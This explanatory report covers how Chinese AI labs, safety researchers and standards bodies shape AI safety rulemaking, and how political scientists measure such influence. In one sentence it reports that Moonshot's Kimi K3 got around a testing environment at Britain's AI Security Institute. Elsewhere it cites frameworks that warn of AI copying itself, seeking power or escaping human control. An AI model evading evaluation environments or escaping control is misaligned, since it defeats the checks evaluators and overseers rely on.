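# How AI lab founders, safety researchers and standards bodies influence AI safety rules in China

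## Who makes AI safety rules in China and when outsiders can speak

Chinese Communist Party and state bodies write the laws, regulations, ministry rules, technical standards and advisory documents that govern artificial intelligence in China. Since 2021 the government has issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and video, chatbots and, in 2026, AI companions. Officials published a draft of each and invited comments before finishing it, but they do not publish the comments they receive and do not have to act on them. They also meet companies and academics in private. Outsiders therefore cannot easily see how much the people who build and study AI in China shape the rules, and observers disagree about it.

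### The Party, the ministries and the legislature

Party commissions in Beijing set the direction of policy, and state ministries write and enforce rules in their own names. Often the same people do both. The clearest case is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that drafts most binding AI rules. *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* (Brussee, 2026) describes it as functionally a Party institution under the Central Propaganda Department, which uses a state "nameplate" when it issues regulations and punishes companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) reports that the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs the office of the Party commission that supervises it and serves as a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. This dual status affects when outsiders can comment, because the CAC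 invites comments on drafts that it issues as a state body, but Brussee found that it had never done so for documents under its Party name.

Several other bodies also shape AI policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the industry and works on technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, steers investment and computing infrastructure. Asia Society judges that the NDRC's influence over AI is growing, even though it is not mainly a technical agency. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and oversees research ethics, and an expert committee attached to it published general principles for AI in 2019. The Ministry of Public Security polices networks and cybercrime. The State Council, China's cabinet, sits above the ministries. The National People's Congress, the legislature, has put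 AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) argued that Xi Jinping set the overall direction but did not decide everything important about the AI rules. No one would contradict his stated wishes, but state media did not describe him as directing the rules, and Sheehan could often trace individual provisions to think tanks and academics. Xi has since taken a more visible interest, attending the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026.

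Outsiders have a chance to influence the rules because no Chinese body both specialises in evaluating the most capable AI models and has authority over them. An Asia Society briefing calls this the expertise-authority gap and finds a similar one in Washington. Officials who can write rules need help from people who understand the models, many of whom work in companies, universities and think tanks.

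### The kinds of document and their legal force

Chinese officials use at least six kinds of document to govern AI. The table lists them from the strongest to the weakest.

| Document | Who issues it | Legal force | Example that bears on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, and superior to everything below | Cybersecurity Law, which gained an article on AI in 2025 |
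| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding nationwide | Network Data Security Management Regulations (2024), with a clause on training data |
| Departmental rule | The CAC or a ministry, often with co-issuers | Binding within the issuers' remit | Rules on synthetic content (2022) and on generative AI (2023) |
| Normative document | The same bodies | Officials apply it, but it cannot create new penalties | Measures on labelling AI-generated content (2025) |
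| National standard | The state standards authority, from a committee's draft | Mandatory or merely recommended, depending on the standard | Standard on the format of AI labels (2025) |
| Framework | A standards committee or similar body | None | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025 and 2026) |

A document's legal force is a poor guide to how much companies must do to follow it. According to Legal 500, the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law creates no detailed duties but is useful as a basis for later rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than thirty measures in the framework's second version. They cover the different stages of a model's life and include a way to roll back to an earlier version and checks on third-party tools. No company faces a fine for ignoring these measures, but *How China Views AI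 Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the framework as a roadmap for standards. A lab that gets a sentence into the framework may therefore see it reused in a text with greater force.

The ranking also limits what the CAC can do alone. Brussee explains that it may issue departmental rules only within the remit that higher authorities have given it. When a subject also falls under another ministry, the CAC has to work through the State Council or have that ministry sign the rule as a co-issuer. Each co-issuer is in principle another body that outsiders can approach. A company that fails to persuade a content regulator may do better with MIIT, whose job includes helping the industry to grow.

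A document's rank also determines whether the public sees a draft. State Council regulations require a 30-day comment period for administrative regulations and departmental rules. Since 2019, the CAC has also held comment periods for its normative documents, though the legal requirement for these is looser. It never opens its policy documents, a separate category, to comment.

### One rule from idea to enforcement

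China's 2022 rule on "deep synthesis" went through every stage of rulemaking an outsider would want to know about. "Deep synthesis" is the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered text, sound, images and video.

Sheehan dates the Party's concern about deepfakes to 2017–2019, and in December 2020 the Party's Central Committee called for measures to address them. In the early years of such an issue, scholars, journalists, scientists and corporate lobbyists can publicly debate what the problem is and what to do about it, within limits that the Party sets. Sheehan found this debate unusually lively for AI, perhaps because the questions were technical and new, and because ministries and state firms had no established positions to defend. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, took part by popularising the phrase "deep synthesis" as a milder substitute for "deepfake".

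Once the Central Committee had approved the issue for regulation, the CAC wrote the text. Outsiders can take part in drafting only by invitation. The CAC often borrows experts from other ministries' think tanks and regularly holds closed-door meetings with companies and specialists it selects. Government agencies with rival interests then review the draft and bargain over it. Outsiders have no formal role at this stage. A firm's best hope is a ministry willing to argue its case, and there is rarely a public record of their exchanges.

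The CAC released the deep synthesis draft on 28 January 2022. Once a draft is public, anyone, including foreign companies, may comment by email or post, or through a Ministry of Justice website if the document counts as legislation. Brussee stresses that commenters have no institutional channel for discussing the draft with its drafters. There is usually only one round of comments, and internal deliberation has normally finished by then, so earlier scholars expected little to change after publication. The CAC's heavy revision of its generative AI draft in 2023 is the best-known exception.

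On 25 November 2022 the CAC issued the final text jointly with MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. It required providers to put a "conspicuous label in a reasonable position" on synthetic content that might mislead people. A standards committee decides details such as what counts as conspicuous and which position is reasonable, and in 2025 a mandatory national standard set the format of the labels. Company engineers are well placed to influence the rules at this stage because they know what a product can do and what a requirement will cost.

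Enforcement creates further contact between companies and regulators. Providers have to file their algorithms in a government registry, and the filings lead to meetings. Sheehan writes that at the first of these meetings, CAC officials reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", so company staff used metaphors and simplified language. The CAC still penalizes violations. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the regulator sanctioned Jianying and Jimeng AI, two apps from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, in 2026 for breaking the labelling requirements.

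When Chinese regulators find a rule inadequate, they tend to add another on top of it. The draft rule on generative AI appeared less than five months after the deep synthesis rule and covered almost the same issues. Companies complain that this is confusing, but lobbyists who fail to change one rule usually soon get a chance to influence another.

### The two meanings of anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Either translation is defensible where the 2021 algorithm rule requires a company to complete an *anquan* self-assessment. In AI policy, the term covers two different aims. One is to control content by stopping systems from producing or spreading material that the Party regards as a danger to its rule or to social order. The other is to prevent frontier risk, meaning severe harm from highly capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks,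 or an AI that escapes human control.

Officials often pursue both at once. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six principal risks of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) highlights one of them, the threat to the political regime. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chen also wrote that month that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

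"Control" is just as ambiguous. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's Shanghai speech observed that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's explicit mention of "loss of control" (*shikong*) over AI was new and closer to what safety researchers mean, though the same contributor doubted that it showed a concern with alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match human intentions. These ambiguities make influence hard to measure, because more mentions of *anquan* in a final text may be a success for safety researchers or for censors.

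The binding rules began as controls on content. Sheehan traces the 2021 algorithm rule to a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps, whose automated feeds threatened the Party's power to set the public agenda. Under the rule, platforms must "actively transmit positive energy". The deep synthesis rule prohibits fake news, and the 2023 rules require public chatbots to respect core socialist values.

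Concerns other than censorship also shaped the rules early on. After reporters and academics documented the dangerous schedules of food delivery workers, officials added worker protections to the algorithm rule, along with limits on price discrimination. The rule on AI companions, which the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026, is even less about censorship. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Providers must also remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use, according to a University of Cologne commentary. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on liability for harm from AI. Providers of generative software are liable for harm only if they are at fault, writes Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety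 Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*.

Rules on frontier risk have developed differently, mostly through documents near the bottom of the table. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, of September 2024, stated that a future AI that obtains resources by itself, copies itself and seeks power could not be ruled out. The version issued a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that, under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

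Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, thinks Western commentators miss this second strand. Sacks (2026) wrote in the *Financial Times* in November, in an article that the newspaper *Al Bayan* carried in Arabic, that Americans use China's supposed indifference to AI safety as an excuse for blocking safeguards at home. She grants that censorship is central and that the state reviews models before release mainly to check that they comply with censorship rules. But she also cites a September 2026 report with links to the CAC, which covers attacks on power grids and hospitals as well as a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and recommends evaluations before deployment. This is good evidence that Chinese officials take frontier risk seriously, but weaker evidence that they compel companies to act on it, because her examples of binding obligations concern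 companion chatbots and liability for ordinary injuries.

### Founders, safety researchers and standards bodies

The first group that might influence these rules consists of the founders of China's frontier labs, the companies and institutes that build its most capable general models. Five labs matter most here:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is the creation of Liang Wenfeng, who founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer.
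- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin, a computer scientist, co-founded it in 2023.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. The Tsinghua professor Tang Jie is a co-founder, and its models carry the name GLM.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, dates from 2021. Its founder, Yan Junjie, came from the computer vision company SenseTime.
- Alibaba's Qwen team works inside the e-commerce and cloud company that Jack Ma co-founded in 1999.

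These labs' models are advanced enough that frontier risks concern them directly. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. The labs' founders also have reason to be careful about what they say publicly. After Ma publicly criticized the government, the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, was cancelled, and Sheehan counts this among the decisions Xi made himself.

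The safety researchers are closer to the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying as policy entrepreneurs, people who put their time and reputation into getting an idea adopted. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Xue is a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, and Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Zeng Yi runs an institute for AI safety and governance under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI in 2025. Concordia AI works on AI safety in China and connects researchers there with colleagues abroad.

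Of the three groups, the standards bodies are the least like outsiders. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical requirements behind the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and issued the AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests AI systems and convenes companies, and its experts have worked closely with the CAC on AI policy. Both bodies belong to the official system, but company engineers can bring them technical arguments that would be out of place in a letter to a ministry.

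## What consultative authoritarianism means and what it predicts

Consultative authoritarianism is one-party rule in which the party regularly asks outsiders for advice but makes every decision itself. Political scientists developed the concept from Chinese cases such as health care reform and charity law, mostly before the government regulated AI. They disagree about why a party that could ignore outsiders consults them, and the reason affects whose advice officials use.

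### Origins of the concept

Brussee credits the term to two articles. In 2003 Jean-Pierre Cabestan asked whether China was moving towards an authoritarianism that was "both elitist and consultative". Ten years later Jessica Teets used the phrase for a relationship between the state and civil society in which officials gave charities and campaign groups more freedom but found less direct ways to control them. Steve Tsang's 2009 label, "consultative Leninism", emphasises the Party. In Tsang's account, the Party listens to stay in power, and it tries to steer public opinion as well as respond to it.

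He and Warren (2011), in *Authoritarian Deliberation*, asked how persuasion could matter in a country without competitive elections. They distinguished democracy, which gives people votes and rights in the matters that affect them, from deliberation, which is communication in which people influence each other by persuasion. A ruling party can allow deliberation without democracy. He and Warren thought that Chinese officials had begun to do this because giving orders worked badly in a complicated market economy. They thought deliberation could either strengthen authoritarian rule or lead towards democracy. So far the first outcome looks closer to the truth, since comment periods have spread and the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018.

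In a survey experiment published in 2017, Rory Truex showed some respondents the national legislature's online portals for public participation. Only those who were less educated and had little access to politics became more satisfied with the government. If that holds more widely, an online comment form will do little to win over lab founders and professors, who will judge a consultation by what it changes.

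### Consultation and related practices

In a consultation, the government asks outsiders for their views and then decides alone. In April and May 2019, for example, the Ministry of Transport took comments on a draft rule about traffic safety on inland rivers. *Notice the Comment?* (Balla, Wan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ministry received 221 comments and planned to adopt 53 and reject 167.

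Deliberation requires a discussion in which people can change their minds. Officials in Wenling, a coastal city in Zhejiang province, have brought together random samples of residents to discuss the local budget and then given priority to projects the residents favoured. Brussee uses "deliberation" only for cases like this, where citizens and officials reach a decision together. The looser definition used by He and Warren would also cover a closed-door meeting at which an engineer persuades the CAC to drop a requirement. An emailed comment that gets no reply hardly counts under either definition.

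Brussee uses "responsiveness" to mean that officials react to opinions they did not ask for. Chinese citizens send complaints and requests to online government mailboxes and forums, and Balla and colleagues cite research showing that officials answer about as often as officials in democracies do. Balla and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any link between what the public wants and what the government does.

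In lobbying, people outside government make the first approach. *Local lobbying in single-party authoritarian systems* (Wang and Duckett, 2023) describes business associations in the northern city of Tianjin that sent reports to policymakers, invited them to events and sought press coverage for their members' concerns.

Co-optation works by giving a potential critic a position worth keeping. A private entrepreneur who takes a seat in a local legislature can reach officials more easily and has more to lose by offending them.

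The same person can do several of these things in a year. A founder might lobby for a meeting, give advice there when officials ask, and later accept a seat on an advisory body. All of these are forms of access, meaning chances to present a view to officials. Access becomes influence only if it changes the rule.

### Why a ruling party asks for advice

The simplest reason for officials to consult outsiders is that they lack information. They can't learn from competitive elections or a free press that a policy is failing, and they may know little about the industry they regulate. If this is their main motive, we would expect them to use advice from people who know what they don't, including critics, and a lab's engineers to matter more than its famous founder. *Lobbying the Autocrat* (Grömping and Teets 2023) argues that authoritarian governments want expertise, but that they want less of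 the information advocacy groups produce than democratic governments do, and control those groups more tightly. An expert who explains why a safety test fails is therefore useful to them, but they may see a movement demanding that the government adopt a better test as a threat.

Another reason to consult is legitimacy. People may accept a rule more readily if they had a chance to comment on it, and Brussee, citing the political scientist Dimitar Gueorguiev, points out that consultation can have this effect even when the text stays the same. Officials with this motive need many visible participants but don't need to take their advice, so a meeting with a well-known founder would serve the purpose even if officials ignored what the founder said.

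Beijing also has trouble controlling local officials, who carry out national policy but often have other interests. In *China's Approach to Governance Reform*, Stromseth, Malesky and Gueorguiev (2017) study whether public participation and transparency reduce corruption and improve compliance with the law. The most useful advice for controlling local officials comes from people who deal with local governments and can report what they do. Beijing may also consult the officials themselves, since it needs their cooperation. AI companies that do business in many provinces would have useful advice, though more about how a rule works in practice than about what it should require.

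Finally, ministries consult outsiders to win arguments with each other. Yoel Kornreich and two co-authors found that consultation helped break a deadlock over health care reform, but also that ministries sometimes invited only scholars who already agreed with them. In *The politics of consultative authoritarianism*, Kornreich reports that expert consultation is now standard for major policies, and links the quality of the discussion to competition between bureaucracies. On this account, an outsider's advice counts when a ministry can use it. A safety researcher might get a clause into a rule because the argument was good or because the CAC needed a scientist on its side against MIIT, and the final text would look the same either way.

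### The Cybersecurity Law and the E-Commerce Law

A 2017 study by Jinting Deng and Pinxin Liu shows how much consultation can vary within one field. It compares the drafting of the Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016, with that of the E-Commerce Law, passed in 2018. Both laws regulate the internet and were drafted under Xi Jinping, so neither the general subject nor the period explains the difference in consultation.

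Participation in drafting the Cybersecurity Law was a formality. As Brussee summarises the study, the drafters considered few opposing views because the Party's leadership regarded the law's basic principles as non-negotiable. Several regulators had interests that directly contradicted the CAC's, but the CAC had a higher political status and pushed them aside. If ministries could barely change the text, companies had little to gain by finding one to speak for them.

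The E-Commerce Law involved real negotiation, and internet companies got much of what they wanted. They bypassed the regulators, sent reports straight to the leadership and won its support. The draft then incorporated practices that the companies already followed.

The two laws turned out differently because of the Party's centre, not because one drafter was more open-minded than the other. The centre had already decided what it wanted on cybersecurity and gave the CAC the authority to impose it. It had fewer fixed views on e-commerce, so companies could persuade it. For AI founders, a regulator's attitude may therefore matter less than whether the leadership has made up its mind.

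Two cases cannot prove this. The laws differed in other ways, including how much money companies stood to make or lose, and the E-Commerce Law was still a draft when Deng and Liu published. Like some other scholars, they also expected published drafts to change little, but the generative AI rule changed more than that. Their explanation of the two laws may fit that rule better, because by 2023 the leadership wanted both control over chatbots and an industry that could compete with America's, so there was again something to negotiate.

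### How companies lobby

Other companies have also approached the state directly, as the e-commerce companies did. Kennedy's *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005) drew on more than 300 interviews with company executives, association representatives and officials. It found that lobbying affected many national economic policies, including taxes, intellectual property rights and technical standards. How actively a firm lobbied depended on its size, technical sophistication and ownership, and on how concentrated its industry was. According to Wang and Duckett, Kennedy even argued that political institutions were irrelevant, because large state firms and multinationals lobbied in Beijing much as they would in a democracy.

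Wang and Duckett disagree. Wang made three research trips to Tianjin between 2011 and 2013, carried out 49 interviews, and spent three weeks observing two chambers of commerce from the inside. Private businesspeople from other parts of China had set up these chambers, and most had few contacts in the local government. Much of the chambers' work, such as supplying expertise and getting to know officials, would be familiar in Washington or Brussels. But the chambers also helped officials with routine work and helped the Party set up cells inside member companies. They could not win favour by donating to election campaigns, so their leaders became legislators and they hired retired officials.

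These findings come from one city more than a decade ago, and from associations of outsiders who had to work harder than most for attention. Still, they suggest that Chinese companies gain access partly by providing political services. An AI lab that helps a ministry draft a standard or test a rival's model may be doing something similar. If so, its help is weak evidence that it agrees with the rule.

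A firm's size also affects how it can lobby officials. Li and Zhan (2023), in *Environmental Clientelism*, studied private firms facing closure in the environmental crackdowns under Xi. Large firms lobbied officials directly, while small ones depended on business associations. In AI, the same pattern would favour Alibaba over a start-up with a few dozen staff, although a start-up that builds one of the country's best models has expertise that an ordinary small factory lacks.

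### What the audits found

Unlike most lobbying, notice-and-comment, the practice of publishing drafts for written comment, leaves at least a partial public record. Balla and Xie (2021), in *Diffusion or Abandonment?*, checked the websites of 24 central ministries and 31 provincial-level governments in 2014 and again in 2021 to see whether the practice had lasted. It might not have, because ambitious Chinese officials often drop their predecessors' reforms and Xi had concentrated power in the meantime.

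The practice of publishing drafts and inviting comments had lasted. The number of governments and ministries doing so rose from 36 to 48 out of 55, with fifteen adopting the practice and only three giving it up. Those with available figures also consulted more often, on average 2.05 times a month in the later audit, up from 0.79 in the earlier one. Provinces accounted for much of the growth, and 94 percent of them consulted online in 2021, compared with 79 percent of ministries.

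The exceptions were the Ministry of Public Security and the National Ethnic Affairs Commission, which both handle politically sensitive matters and had closed their comment pages. The Ministry of Public Security also co-issues AI rules, so a company that wants to comment on one of those has to go through the CAC's consultation. The audit did not cover the CAC itself.

Balla and Xie also found far fewer published comments than published drafts. Among the bodies that consulted, the share that disclosed anything about what commenters had written rose from 19 to 40 percent. The whole increase came from the provinces. Only three central ministries disclosed this information in 2014, and only three did in 2021.

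Balla and colleagues then examined what officials did with the comments. In 2020 they searched 58 government websites and found 16 bodies that published both comments, at least in summary, and replies. Fourteen were provincial or city governments, and the two national bodies were the Ministry of Transport and the central bank. The researchers collected records of 1,233 consultations held between 2004 and 2020, and the texts of 653 individual comments with their replies.

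| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Consultations that received any public response | 599 of 1,233 (49 percent) |
| Responses that agreed with all or most comments, where the response took a position | 72 percent of 382 |
| Individual comments that officials accepted in full, where the reply took a position | 40 percent of 594 |
| Individual comments that officials rejected | 49 percent of 594 |
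| Average wait for a response after comments closed | 49 days |

More than half of the consultations that disclosed a number drew seven comments or fewer. Central ministries took about 42 days longer to respond than local governments, wrote shorter responses and agreed less often. Critical comments received longer replies than favourable ones, and those replies were more likely to give reasons, which suggests that officials read the comments. But commenters who mentioned professional expertise or personal experience did no better than others, and officials were more likely to disagree with comments that proposed a specific change. Both findings fit poorly with the idea that officials consult to gather information.

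These figures probably overstate how responsive the system is. Balla and colleagues consider their results an upper bound because they could study only the bodies that disclosed the most. They also did not compare drafts with final texts, so they could not tell whether officials who called a suggestion acceptable then changed the rule. They acknowledge that the replies could be "merely window dressing".

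### Does consultation change policy?

The strongest evidence that consultation can change policy comes from studies that compared drafts with final texts. In 2008 the NDRC published a plan to overhaul the health care system and received tens of thousands of comments on its website. Kornreich later found that the more comments asked for a provision to change, the more likely the government was to change it. This is better evidence of influence than a polite reply, though officials may already know about a problem that annoys thousands of people.

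In *Listening and Learning* (2024), Teets studied the 2023 revision of the Charity Law, which was passed in 2016 and governs how charities register and raise money. Teets counted how often topics appeared in reports from expert workshops and in successive drafts of the revision, and interviewed people at five organisations that had tried to influence it. Experts wanted easier access to public fundraising and got it. A charity can now apply for a fundraising permit after one year of registration instead of two. The drafters responded to the experts' tax requests in much less detail. They also paid growing attention to which level of government should supervise charities, a question the experts had hardly raised. By the next round of workshops the experts were discussing it too, so the officials had also influenced the experts.

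Word counts cannot show who persuaded whom or what happened in private meetings, but the interviews fill some of the gap. The China Foundation Development Forum, a well-connected association, found two articles in the second draft that repeated its own suggestions almost unchanged. Its representative still thought that a proposal had to fall within what the government was already willing to accept, and that this mattered more than reputation or the number of supporters.

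There is also good evidence for the view that consultation is display, including the Cybersecurity Law. Balla and colleagues studied unusually open governments, and even these gave no public response in many consultations. The Chinese legal scholar Shen Kui thought it "doubtful" that the process would make officials responsive, because the regulations do not oblige them to pay attention to comments.

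Still, an unchanged draft does not prove that a consultation was only for show. Balla and colleagues note that comments seldom lead to major changes in the United States either, and that American scholars have compared their country's notice-and-comment process to Kabuki theatre. Stronger evidence for the display view would be a case in which outsiders pointed out a serious practical fault and officials left it in, even though they could have fixed it without political damage.

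The two sides mostly draw their cases from different kinds of policy. Consultation looks genuine in health care, charity and commerce, but looks like a formality where the Party's own security is at stake. AI rules cover both kinds of issue in the same document, so they are a useful test, but neither side can assume that conclusions from its cases apply to them.

Teets's study also describes how consultation has changed under Xi. In 2017 he told the Party congress that he wanted a responsive government, and his administration has kept and expanded public comment. But it prefers to hear from people one at a time, through written comments or private meetings with chosen experts. It is warier of conferences and media campaigns, where groups form a common position. Teets's interviewees considered private meetings the most effective channel. Officials had told one researcher that they paid most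 attention to academics, partly because both had attended the same universities. Smaller groups without such connections had to compare drafts to learn whether they had succeeded.

Teets thinks this arrangement serves the government badly, because it hears only from elites and misses the ideas that open discussion produces. In AI the loss may be smaller, since few people outside the labs and top universities understand frontier models in detail. But the arrangement still leaves out users, workers, and any researcher whose warnings are unwelcome to both the industry and the state.

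### Predictions for AI rules

The studies above suggest predictions that can be tested against AI rules. Some of these predictions compete, and a heavily revised draft may fit more than one, because texts also change when ministries disagree.

- Clauses that protect the Party's control of information should survive from draft to final text almost unchanged, while clauses that mainly raise companies' costs should soften. A rule that gave up a censorship requirement because companies found it distasteful would contradict this.
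- If ministries consult to settle their disputes, rules with several co-issuers should change more than rules the CAC issues alone, and successful outsiders should have an ally in one of the ministries.
- People whom officials invite to private meetings should get more of what they want than people who only send comments. A major change that appeared in public comments and had no supporter inside the system would be strong evidence the other way.
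- If officials mainly lack information, outsiders should have most influence where the subject is technical and new, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Their influence should shrink as the state trains its own experts.
- If officials mainly want legitimacy, they should publicise their meetings with founders and scientists, but the substance of the rules should hardly move afterwards.
- Companies should win concessions when the leadership is worried about growth or competition with the United States, and lose them when its priorities change, even if their arguments stay the same.

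## How to tell influence from access, and how it has been measured

An outsider has influenced a rule if the rule would have been different if the outsider had not acted. Testing this means comparing the rule that officials issued with the one they would have issued otherwise, which nobody can observe. Political scientists have long defined power in a similar way. Robert Dahl wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something "that B would not otherwise do" (quoted in Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, *Lobbying Influence*, 2021).

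Influence on a rule does not always change its text. Suppose the Ministry of Public Security wants to tighten a clause after the draft is out, and an AI lab persuades the CAC to leave it alone. The lab has influenced the rule, because the clause would otherwise have become stricter. Similarly, a lab that seems to have lost an argument may have prevented an outcome it wanted even less.

Bell and Hindmoor, who interviewed corporate lobbyists in Australia for *Influence Rather Than Power*, use "influence" more narrowly, to mean only successful persuasion. They think companies usually resort to power only when persuasion has failed. The broader meaning is more practical for Chinese AI rules, because an observer who can't hear the conversation can't tell whether a founder convinced officials or worried them.

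### Access, preference attainment and luck

Access is easier to get than influence. The political scientists Andreas Dür and Dirk De Bièvre asked whether campaign groups concerned with development, human rights and the environment had changed European trade policy. They surveyed these groups and business lobbies, and studied two sets of negotiations in depth. According to MZES's *State-Society Relations in European Trade Policy*, they found that the campaigners had gained access to policymakers but had mostly failed to change the outcome. They argued that this was because the groups could neither threaten nor improve anyone's chances of re-election or reappointment. Chinese lab founders cannot offer votes either, but they have models and expertise that officials want.

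Preference attainment means that a rule matches what an actor wanted. It looks more like influence than access does, but it can also occur without influence. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses how the philosopher Brian Barry separated influence from preference attainment. He defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability.

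A study that counts only successes can rank companies' influence in the wrong order. Suppose a ministry has an 80 percent chance of exempting research from a rule without any lobbying, and one company's lobbying raises the chance to 90 percent. Another company lobbies a hostile ministry and raises its chance of an exemption from 10 to 50 percent. The first company is more likely to succeed, but the second company's lobbying has four times the effect, 40 percentage points compared with 10.

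### Two invented cases

A lab founder can have access to officials and get the rule he wanted without having influenced it. For example, the CAC's leaders might decide on a Monday to exempt research from a new rule on AI models, two days before the founder of a frontier lab meets senior officials and argues for the same exemption. When the CAC publishes the rule on Friday with the exemption in it, anyone who had read about the meeting would think the founder had influenced the rule, but the exemption would have been there without the meeting.

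If Monday's decision was provisional and the founder talked a senior official out of reversing it, he would have made a difference. His influence depends on whether the decision was still open when he spoke, which outsiders can rarely find out.

Suppose a company wants the government to drop a requirement to register every new version of a model. MIIT, the industry ministry, has already spent months urging the CAC to drop it. The company writes to MIIT in support, and the final rule leaves the requirement out. If MIIT would have won the argument anyway, the company was lucky in Barry's sense. But if MIIT was losing until it showed the CAC the cost figures in the company's letter, the company influenced the rule, even though it changed nobody's mind at MIIT.

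A counterfactual test can miss influence when several companies make the same request. If any one of ten letters would have been enough to persuade the CAC, removing a single letter changes nothing, so no company appears to have had influence. Testing all ten letters together avoids this problem. Researchers may therefore be able to show that the industry influenced a rule without being able to credit a particular company, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

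### When officials soften a rule before anyone asks

Officials sometimes weaken a rule before proposing it because they expect opposition. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) gives the example of European farm policy, where the European Commission probably considers how farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform. The lobbies then have little need to lobby, so a researcher who counts their meetings and letters may conclude that they have little influence.

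*Structural lobbying power* (2026) surveyed interest group leaders in eight European polities. Leaders of larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted, even when they had lobbied little, which anticipation would explain. On Covid-19 policy, business groups and economically important sectors also did better. These are the leaders' own impressions, but a leader whose organisation barely lobbied has no obvious reason to exaggerate what its lobbying achieved.

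Scholars disagree about whether to call such firms lucky. The political scientist Keith Dowding describes capitalists as "systematically lucky", because the structure of society gives them what they want without any effort. Lukes and Haglund object that an advantage which keeps going to the same people can't be due to chance. Governments depend on business for investment and growth, so companies constrain politicians just by carrying on as usual, and how much they do so depends on laws and institutions that people chose. If the CAC goes easy on DeepSeek because the leadership wants a Chinese rival to OpenAI, calling DeepSeek lucky leaves out the main reason for its treatment.

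Still, officials anticipating a lab's interests is different from the lab influencing them. Officials would make an anticipatory concession to DeepSeek even if it never lobbied, but might not if the company didn't exist. Only lobbying that changes the rule shows that consultation works, because a lab whose interests officials already have in mind would do just as well under a government that never asked for advice.

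### Ranking the evidence

Researchers can't observe what China's AI rules would have been if a given person or group had not tried to shape them, so they have to infer influence from what they can observe. The table ranks the available kinds of evidence from weak to strong.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting took place | Access | Officials wanted publicity, or had already decided |
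| The final text matches a known wish | Preference attainment | A ministry wanted the same thing, or officials anticipated the wish |
| The text changed after a documented submission | The outsider asked before the change appeared | Others asked too, or ministries struck a bargain among themselves |
| Wording or a drafter's testimony traces the change to its source | Influence, if the trace is reliable | Both sides copied a third text, or the witness is mistaken |

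*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) offers a way to rank evidence by whether it must be present if an explanation is true and whether it is enough to confirm the explanation. Evidence that is neither necessary nor sufficient is a "straw in the wind". A "hoop test" is necessary but not sufficient, so failing it rules out an explanation but passing it does not confirm one. "Smoking gun" evidence is sufficient but not necessary. A "doubly decisive" test is both, so it confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals. Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, because the same fact can be weak or strong evidence depending on what else the researcher knows.

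A photograph of a founder with a minister is only weak evidence of influence, known in process tracing as a "straw in the wind". The date of the meeting can serve as a "hoop test", which a claim of influence must pass to remain plausible. If officials had irrevocably settled the text before the meeting, that meeting did not influence it.

A match between the final text and a known wish is evidence of influence only if the wish is genuine. Oeri and colleagues point out that lobbyists may overstate their demands because they expect to bargain. The opposite problem may be worse in China, where a cautious founder might ask in public only for what the government already seems willing to give. Such a founder would score almost perfectly on preference attainment but might have no influence.

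A change to a draft rule that follows a documented submission is better evidence of influence, because the published draft shows what officials had proposed beforehand. The evidence is stronger still if the request was specific and unusual and the change matches it in detail. If every company in the industry asked for lower costs and the final rule is cheaper to follow, we learn little about any one company's influence.

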